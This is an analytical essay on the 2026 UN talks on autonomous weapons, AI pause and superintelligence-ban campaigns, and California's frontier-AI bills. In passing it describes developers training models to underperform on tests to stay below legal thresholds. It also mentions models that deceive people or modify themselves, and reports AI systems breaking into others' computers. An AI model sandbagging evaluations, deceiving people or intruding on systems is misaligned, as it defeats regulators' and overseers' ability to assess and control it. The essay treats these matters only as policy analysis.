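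The September description, like the campaign's own definition, leaves out software that only proposes targets. WOZ reports that the United States used AI to select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted more than 168 deaths. If an officer approved that strike, a treaty built on the September description would not have covered it.

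Løvold wrote in October that American and Russian delegates had deleted or watered down widely supported provisions of the report before its adoption. A person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post it was "death by a thousand paper cuts". Løvold's article doesn't list the changes, so it is hard to tell from it whether the report lost prohibitions or mostly emphasis.

The group's draft opened with a warning that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so any state could strike a paragraph late in the talks, even if all the others had provisionally accepted it. States could also agree on the wording without agreeing on what it meant. Turkey said it would join the consensus on its own "clear understanding" of the elements, according to another United Nations transcript.

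### Rival mandates

The expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2026, so the review conference had to agree on a new one or let the work lapse. Austria and six other states had proposed 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol that year.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the question, circulated a slower plan. It provided 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028, when the draft protocol would be due. This was slightly more negotiating time than the seven states wanted, but it gave opponents an extra year. Norway wanted any mandate to call for prohibitions and regulations, while Egypt stressed a fixed end date.

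Løvold reports that Stop Killer Robots asked for the one-year deadline. The campaign urged governments to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol or that left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. The American government largely wanted each state to impose its own controls in line with existing laws of war, and the Pentagon had set up a working group on the weapons. Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous technology. According to JURIST, Russia also cited its own 2024 paper, in which it said the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

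The argument from existing law is serious. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a government unsure how a technology will develop has some reason to prefer guidelines it can revise. Most governments at the conference replied that these laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Self-interest also plays a part. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to be constrained.

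### The night of 20–21 November

Before anyone could discuss a mandate, Russia reopened an old dispute about observers. It objected that the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, kept using its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and to stop speaking altogether if any member complained that they were being political. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two smaller CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting their agendas. The United States also criticised the Russian conditions, so the two countries did not agree on everything.

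The review conference opened on Monday with the same dispute. From Tuesday, delegates discussed autonomous weapons informally, behind closed doors. Campaigners could talk to them in the corridors but could not hear who was asking for what. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* describes talks held the same way in 2023, after a similar Russian objection.

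The fullest account of the drafts is Løvold's. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation of the changes he reports.

| When | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty gave up | What they kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A one-year deadline | The backing of a clear majority |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Nothing final, but every important term was open again | Their own wording, as one option |
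| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | A firm promise of new rules, which would now come only "where appropriate" | The words "negotiations" and "protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol" | Apparently nothing | A term that people understood |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol | The certainty of a treaty | A presumption in favour of one |
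| Later still | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The presumption | Some binding content |
| About 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force | A mention of prohibitions |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions | Russia's agreement |

Supporters made most of these concessions to win over both the United States and Russia, and made the last one to Russia. Løvold reports no matching concession from either country along the way. Everything the supporters obtained came at the end, when everyone accepted a mandate for two years of work on a single instrument. The session finished just before five in the morning, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*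 (2026).

Supporters may have made their concessions in the wrong order. Delegates were saying privately on Friday that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any "negotiations". If so, weakening the treaty's legal form could not win Russia over as long as the text still called for negotiations. Supporters gave up the protocol first and the call for negotiations last, so they had nothing left to trade for the mention of prohibitions. This is a rumor, though, and a delegation that wants concessions has good reason to claim it has no authority to compromise.

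Russia refused even a draft protocol that mainly codified existing law. If its only objection had been that existing law is enough and a protocol would duplicate it, Russia should have had little reason to refuse. It may have feared that even a codifying treaty would lead to new interpretations and regular meetings at which others could accuse it of violations.

#### What the final text confirms

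The final document shows only the last wording, not the abandoned drafts. JURIST's account of the draft final document, with its two-year mandate and undecided legal status, matches the last wording in the table. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that members had settled on "elaborate". Løvold is the source for the steps in between, and his newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

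Exhaustion may have played less of a role in the outcome than the order of events suggests. According to WOZ, the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann was already showing colleagues a paragraph on his phone at a reception on Monday evening. It would have opened the way to negotiations and let states decide later whether the result would be legally or only politically binding. The final text was close to this but left out the word "negotiations".

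A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that treaty in 2024. But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention. In Geneva, the loss of the word "protocol" probably matters more than the change of verb.

The result looks a little better when compared with earlier mandates. In 2021 the CCW's members told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", part of what the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called "a carefully crafted formula". They have now asked for the instrument itself. The group has moved closer to a text, but it took five years to get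 from measures to an instrument of unknown status.

Thöni has also interpreted the mandate generously. He told AFP that the process should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate. This two-tier approach restores roughly what the last edit removed, but Russia does not have to accept his interpretation.

#### Why nobody blocked it

The campaign had told states to reject a mandate like this one, and under the consensus rule a single sympathetic government could have blocked it. In 2011 supporters of the cluster munitions ban used the rule to stop a weaker protocol, but they already had a treaty to protect. In 2026 a veto would have left supporters with no treaty and an expert group whose mandate was about to expire. The campaign's position would have been easier to hold if negotiations had been available in another forum.

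### Two more years, or another forum

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, a sponsor of the one-year plan, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

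Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set out no clear path to a binding instrument. The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on risks from AI, went furthest. In the group's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard".

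Wollenmann made the best case for staying in the CCW. He told WOZ that it is one of the last places where the United States, China and Russia still work together on the laws of war, and that this has value in itself. The United States has left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council but still attends CCW meetings. If these countries help to write a rule, they are more likely to follow it than one written in their absence. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia could spend two years diluting a text and then decline to join. Russia will also have another veto when members decide whether the instrument is binding.

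The harm done by waiting depends on how fast the weapons spread. Tegmark says they are already killing civilians. The Associated Press reports a more limited claim from activists, that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflicts but not yet widely. If that is right, a two-year wait could mean banning weapons that armies already rely on instead of banning them in advance.

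States that want to leave have two main routes. They could vote in the General Assembly to open negotiations there, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Alternatively, a group of willing states could negotiate on its own, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has asked Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" on that model.

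Some experienced governments might lead a treaty process outside the current forum. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand all played important roles in the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, and all sponsored the one-year plan. This weakens Rosert and Sauer's 2020 objection that too few influential states were ready to take the issue elsewhere.

It is much less clear how many states would follow them. The 42 countries that Brazil spoke for in 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". Some European governments may accept limits on their own weapons if Russia takes part in the negotiations, but not if it stays out and can build what it likes. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and five EU members near it left that treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Every recent list of supporters was for talks that included the military powers, so none shows how many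 states would join talks without them.

An autonomous weapons treaty without the main producers would also have less indirect influence than the landmine ban had. Governments outside the landmine ban faced photographs of the wounded and a shrinking market for mines. An army outside an autonomous weapons treaty could add the forbidden function through software, and few people would be able to tell.

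States can negotiate in more than one forum, and the cluster munitions case is a reason to do so. The CCW began its own talks on those weapons in 2007 mainly because Norway had started a process elsewhere. A second negotiation would give supporters a fallback in 2028, which they lacked in November, but it could also give hesitant governments an excuse to wait for the CCW. A parallel process looks better than two years of CCW talks alone, but only if enough of the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate would still want one without Russia and the United States.

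## AI pause campaigns: from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No company stopped, and that summer Musk announced an AI company of his own. In October 2025 the institute organised a second appeal, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence. Less than a year later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that included both a prohibition and a renewed pause.

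### Four demands compared

The 2023 letter was specific about the length of the pause but vague about almost everything else. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill, reprints the letter's main request. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules. They did not explain how to tell whether an unfinished model would be more powerful than GPT-4, or what should happen if the rules were not ready by September.

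PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands a few weeks later, kept the letter's target but dropped the time limit. It wants a treaty that prohibits training general-purpose systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their developers can guarantee safety. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve large training runs. Unlike the letter, PauseAI's proposal specifies how to measure a system's power. It covers any system that has more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or is likely to outperform GPT-4. It excludes narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

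The October 2025 statement is one sentence long. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and "strong public buy-in". The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the prohibition, but as one item in a long list of principles about companies, children, work and political power.

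| Demand | Object | Strength | Duration | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Voluntary halt, then a government moratorium if companies refuse | At least six months | None stated |
| PauseAI's treaty proposal | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | International prohibition, with approval by an agency | Indefinite | A guarantee of safety, and democratic control |
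| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Prohibition | Indefinite | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Superintelligence, and many present uses of AI | Prohibition for superintelligence, principles for the rest | Indefinite | For superintelligence, much the same as in 2025 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the institute made its demand narrower but much longer-lasting. A company that followed the 2023 letter would have had to stop its next training run at once. Under the 2025 statement, the same company could keep training larger models for years, provided that none was superintelligent. The letter's pause might have ended in September 2023, but the prohibition could last for decades, or permanently if scientists never agree that superintelligence can be built safely.

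People can support a ban on superintelligence without giving up anything they already have, as they could with the first demand of the campaign against killer robots. But several AI companies had said they aimed to build superintelligence, while the killer robots campaigners knew of no government that openly planned to build fully autonomous weapons.

The word "development" in the 2025 statement is also ambiguous. If it covers only the last step in building superintelligence, the proposed ban would restrict nobody today, but if it covers any work meant to lead to superintelligence, several companies are already doing what the signatories want to prohibit. The statement doesn't specify who decides when either condition for lifting the ban has been met, so a company could announce a scientific consensus while a few prominent dissenters denied it.

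### Who signed

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, and the best-known were mostly researchers and technology executives. More than 100,000 eventually signed the 2025 statement, and its well-known signatories were a much more varied group. The Future of Life Institute lists five Nobel laureates among the first to sign, along with the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed.

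The declaration has fewer individual signatures but many more organisations behind it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organisations on its website. The news aggregator Particle News reports that just over 40 organisations backed it at its release on 4 March, and names the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among the groups that drafted it. A teachers' union has members, staff and lobbyists, so its support helps a campaign more than the same number of signatures from unconnected people.

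One individual signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he had announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He may see no conflict, since he says he wants superintelligence that people can control. But if someone can sign a prohibition while leading a superintelligence team, the prohibition has some of the ambiguity of "unacceptable harm", the phrase that let governments with and without cluster munitions endorse the same goal.

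### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if they could no longer make it safe, and Anthropic had promised to pause or delay its models if they outgrew its safeguards.

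The bill, introduced on 23 September as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, contains three restrictions. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

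The second is a pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

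The third restriction got less attention but would have the largest immediate effect. It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the abilities to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify its own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that a single trait is enough to trigger the ban. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside the company that made it.

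Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty".

The bill therefore targets superintelligence, as the 2025 statement did, and something close to what the 2023 letter targeted. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover systems somewhat less powerful than those the letter targeted, three and a half years after its publication. The bill also drops the statement's condition for lifting the ban. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would stand until Congress repealed it, though a vote in Congress might be as good a test of public buy-in as any.

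#### Sponsors, backers and prospects

Sanders and Casar are both on the left of American politics, but several current employees of the leading AI companies they want to restrict endorsed their bill (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the present course would most likely end in catastrophe. Their support gives the campaign some of the insider credibility that the retired generals gave the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, though current employees risk more by speaking out.

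Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some groups that share the sponsors' worries did not endorse the ban. One was the Alliance for Secure AI, whose head, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach."

#### The British bill

British legislators also had a bill to ban superintelligent AI by early September, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described the two efforts together. ControlAI, which lobbies for such bans, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bills, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A supporter of the British bill argued that a truly sovereign country cannot let anyone develop such a threat to its national security. That argument might appeal to conservatives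 more than Sanders's attacks on "Big Tech oligarchs" do. But a British ban could not stop a company in California or Shenzhen from building superintelligent AI.

### Stopping just below the line

Taken alone, the American bill's main definition would be fairly easy to avoid. Suppose regulators test a model on a hundred kinds of mental work, and it outperforms a typical worker on sixty but the best specialists on only thirty. Whether it beats human performance in "most" tasks depends on which humans the regulators compare it with. It also depends on who chose the tasks, since a developer could ask for more tasks that its model does badly.

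A developer might also train a model to do worse at certain tasks and restore the abilities later. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, since their summary of 3 September covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level. The summary also applied to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, whereas the definition Stan reports from the introduced bill requires a system to outperform people at most tasks. If press accounts of the text are accurate, the sponsors narrowed their central definition in under three weeks.

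Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, objected to the first version on the day it appeared. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called it naive about the difficulty of measuring AI and said it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". The second definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, is even harder to measure because no one can safely test whether a system could do this. Regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

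The computing threshold for the pause is much easier to check, but developers can deliberately stay under it. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations would be legal under the bill, and in two years the same run would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. Congress or the department would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more companies and universities.

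The list of precursor traits closes most of these gaps, because a developer that stops just short of superintelligence would almost certainly have a model that speeds up AI research or can deceive people. But companies already have such models. The sponsors' September press release said existing models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies are developing now. Those companies could argue about what "greatly" accelerating research means, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

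This makes the pause less temporary than it sounds. Once the department had opened and the pause had ended, companies could apply to resume work on advanced systems, but most of those systems would probably have at least one banned trait. Casar told reporters that the bill would not stop all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. That may be true of specialised tools, but it is less likely to hold for general-purpose models, since most of them can write persuasive falsehoods.

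The pause could also turn out weaker than its sponsors intend, because its end depends on the executive branch. A president who opposed the law could staff the department with officials who shared that view, issue lenient rules and end the pause within months. A president who left the department understaffed would keep the pause in force indefinitely. The 2025 statement's conditions are vague, but they have the advantage of depending on whether the technology is safe rather than on whether an agency is fully staffed.

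By November Casar was talking about a smaller bill. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Reason notes that the September bill mentions the term only once and never defines it. A ban on self-improvement would be narrower than a ban on superintelligence but would take effect sooner. Superintelligence may be years away, whereas the evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. A strict rule against self-improvement would therefore restrict companies' research immediately, and they would probably fight it at least as hard as a ban on superintelligence.

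### Teachers, churches and data centres

In 2023, some of the letter's sharpest critics worked on other harms from AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on a well-known paper about language models replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. The letter had cited their paper in support of the pause. Three years later, the declaration's drafters had unions and churches with them from the beginning.

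They did this mostly by covering more issues. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which bears the date and place of a January meeting in New Orleans, opens by warning of a "race to replace" people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and workers. It then covers privacy, national security, childhood, family and faith. A pastor, a union official and a child-safety campaigner can each find a concern of their own in the first paragraph. Particle News lists protections for children and limits on AI monopolies among the declaration's main points.

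#### A moratorium on buildings

Environmental and local groups had a more concrete target in data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. On 25 March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to stop companies from building new data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would halt both construction and upgrades until Congress passed a law to stop AI companies from releasing products that threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".

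Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave several reasons for their bill to pause the building of new datacenters. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a reasonable pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", and the official summary quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reported the bill in the context of an energy crisis and described it as a way to allow time for federal rules.

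A data centre has advantages over a model as the target of a campaign's demand. It is a large building with a power connection, so an inspector can see whether someone is constructing one, just as a port could check a tanker for separate ballast tanks. It also has neighbours who care about their electricity bills, even if they have never heard of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon had already found common cause against data centres.

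But a ban on new data centres doesn't closely match the danger the letter described. Companies could keep training more powerful models in the data centres they already have, or build new ones abroad, though the bill tries to limit building abroad by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. At home, the ban would also block data centres that only run services such as customer-service chatbots. The release condition covers so many subjects that people who opposed data centres for different reasons could disagree about whether a particular law had met it.

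#### Did the wider coalition blur the demand?

Food & Water Watch, an American environmental group, took up the campaigners' main argument without changing it. Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opens with scientists' warnings that AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and asks people to support the bill for that reason.

The joint march in London in February 2026 brought together a more mixed set of concerns. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a newer group with a broader set of complaints about AI, and a few hundred people walked past technology companies' offices around King's Cross. It was one of the largest protests against AI up to then. MIT Technology Review's reporter found marchers worried about anything from low-quality AI content and abusive images to human extinction. Marching together may have drawn a larger crowd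 than either group could have drawn alone, but a passer-by would have had trouble telling what the marchers wanted a government to do.

Polls offer little evidence on whether mixing the causes helps. In September 2026 Cappelletti cited a survey in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the rise. The survey suggests that environmental groups can bring in a large audience, but not that this audience wants to ban superintelligence. A movement that draws most of its new support from one party may also find it harder to keep supporters from the other.

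The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters that February and reported that more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI and rejected careless development. Voters had to choose one statement from each pair of opposing statements. A large majority for human control is not surprising when the alternative is a reckless race, and the method can't show how many people would accept slower medical research or higher prices to get that control. The institute also organised the declaration that the poll supports.

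Polls from 2023 provide better evidence on wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had recently found 58 to 61% in favour with several other wordings. Rethink Priorities thought its somewhat more neutral question might explain the difference. If so, slanted wording adds several points to support for a pause, but a narrow majority supports one even when the question is more neutral. These polls asked only about a pause, so they can't show whether support rises or falls when the same campaigners also bring up jobs, children and water.

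### Is a pause worth asking for?

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to demand a pause. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 that the demand is useful because it is simple. Most people can understand that a company should stop until it knows how to proceed safely, while few have an opinion about evaluation standards. The demand also lets anyone who wants a licensing scheme present it as the moderate option. Some supporters add that researchers who depend on companies for jobs and access are badly placed to ask for a halt, so people without those ties have to do it.

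PauseAI recruits volunteers into local groups, holds demonstrations and lobbies politicians for a treaty. It keeps its protests legal to avoid frightening off ordinary supporters. People who found that too cautious formed Stop AI, which has blockaded OpenAI's offices and wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human ability. Others thought from the start that the letter calling for a six-month pause asked for too little. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign it and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

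The opposing worry is that a demand with no chance of passing makes its supporters look unserious and excludes them from other policy work. Officials who might have invited a researcher to help write a testing rule may not invite one who wants to close the laboratory. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a different objection in 2023. She thought a pause would probably backfire, because safety researchers learn from working with the newest models and companies could catch up suddenly once it ended.

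Marcus's position shows that how a pause would end can matter as much as whether to ask for one. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes the permanent ban. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority "with high assurance" that they could control them. Companies would then have a reason to solve the control problem instead of lobbying Congress to lift a ban.

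Events in September 2026 fit the claim that a large demand makes smaller ones easier to win. In the three weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, California's governor ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies and Maryland's governor announced a plan to regulate AI. Steinhauser's refusal to endorse the ban could also fit the claim, since the ban could make his group look more measured by comparison. But the summer's incidents had alarmed politicians before the bill existed, and both governors were possible presidential candidates with their own reasons to act. The experiments on radical flanks also count against the claim, since a more radical agenda alone did not raise support for moderate groups.

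The evidence that pause supporters have lost access to officials is no better, because nobody publishes a list of the meetings they were excluded from. A movement can also divide the work so that some groups ask for a halt while others negotiate over details, but this fails if officials treat them all as one campaign.

### Foreign competition and enforcement

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would keep developing AI. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead. He also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Marcus, who shares few of Trump's views on AI, thought a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it fell behind.

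The objection has more force here than it had against the landmine treaty. A country that gave up its anti-personnel mines lost a weapon of modest value, and its neighbour's mines stayed where they were. If the country with the best AI stops while another continues, the second may end up with both the dangerous system and the advantages. As in the models of pollution treaties, restraint by the leader could make it easier for others to stay out. A willing group of small states could not do much either, because few of them have advanced AI projects to pause.

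Sanders and Casar answer that the ban should eventually cover everyone. Their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of superintelligence elsewhere. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan, who negotiated over nuclear weapons with a Soviet leader he distrusted. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, would not accept a compulsory pause at home without an agreement abroad, but the sponsors still want to begin at home. Doing so could show other governments that the United States is serious, or it could leave the country with nothing to offer in negotiations.

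Enforcement is also a problem, even if governments agree. Reagan's inspectors could count missiles, but AI training is harder to check because computers look much the same whatever they are doing, and the finished model fits on a few disks. Large training runs do need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is why PauseAI wants governments to track chip sales. Tracking could work while dangerous systems need enormous data centres. It would work less well as better methods reduce the computing power needed, which would also make the 10²⁵ threshold out of date.

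### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the leading AI company he runs as chief executive, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Smaller experiments would continue. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into making models more capable.

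Anthropic's pause is more limited in almost every way than the one the 2023 letter called for. It covers one model at one company, lasts about a quarter as long, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Amodei announced it publicly, as the letter required, but outsiders have no obvious way to verify it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of the delay's minimum length of 42 days. The difference would make sense if Anthropic's researchers keep finding improvements during the delay and its competitors don't slow down. The estimate comes from a model rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a short pause gains little unless other companies join and research slows along with training.

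Campaigners can still use the delay to challenge the companies' years-old claim that competition prevented them from slowing down, since one of them has now done so voluntarily. But Anthropic can change its mind at any time, so Casar's remark in September that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk applies here too. The delay could even weaken support for a compulsory pause if the public believes that the companies are already dealing with the problem, much as the offer of an easy climate policy reduced support for a carbon tax.

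## Frontier AI regulation: from California's SB 1047 to the federal bills of 2026

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have forbidden companies to release AI models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers much the same models but mostly requires disclosure. By December 2026 members of Congress had made three proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none of them is law.

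### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

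Wiener narrowed the bill several times, most heavily in August 2024. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". In the largest concession, he limited the main penalties to violations that had already caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The earlier text would have let California's attorney general seek penalties for a careless safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong.

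Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and in August it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not endorse the bill. OpenAI opposed it the same day, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Meta, Google and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, remained opposed. The amendments weakened the bill considerably and moved one major company from conditional support to lukewarm approval.

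#### Start-ups and open models

Hardly any start-ups could spend $100 million on a training run, so the bill would rarely have applied to them directly. Founders worried more about how it would affect the models they built on. Meta released its models' weights for free, and it might have stopped if it were held responsible for what other people did with them.

Developers of open models had a related complaint. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can cheaply train away the safeguards. The amendments helped by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. But if someone spent $1,000 removing the safeguards, the original developer would still have been responsible. Supporters of the bill could reply that this was intended, because publishing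 a model is dangerous if $1,000 is enough to turn it into a serious weapon.

#### A false sense of security

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting.

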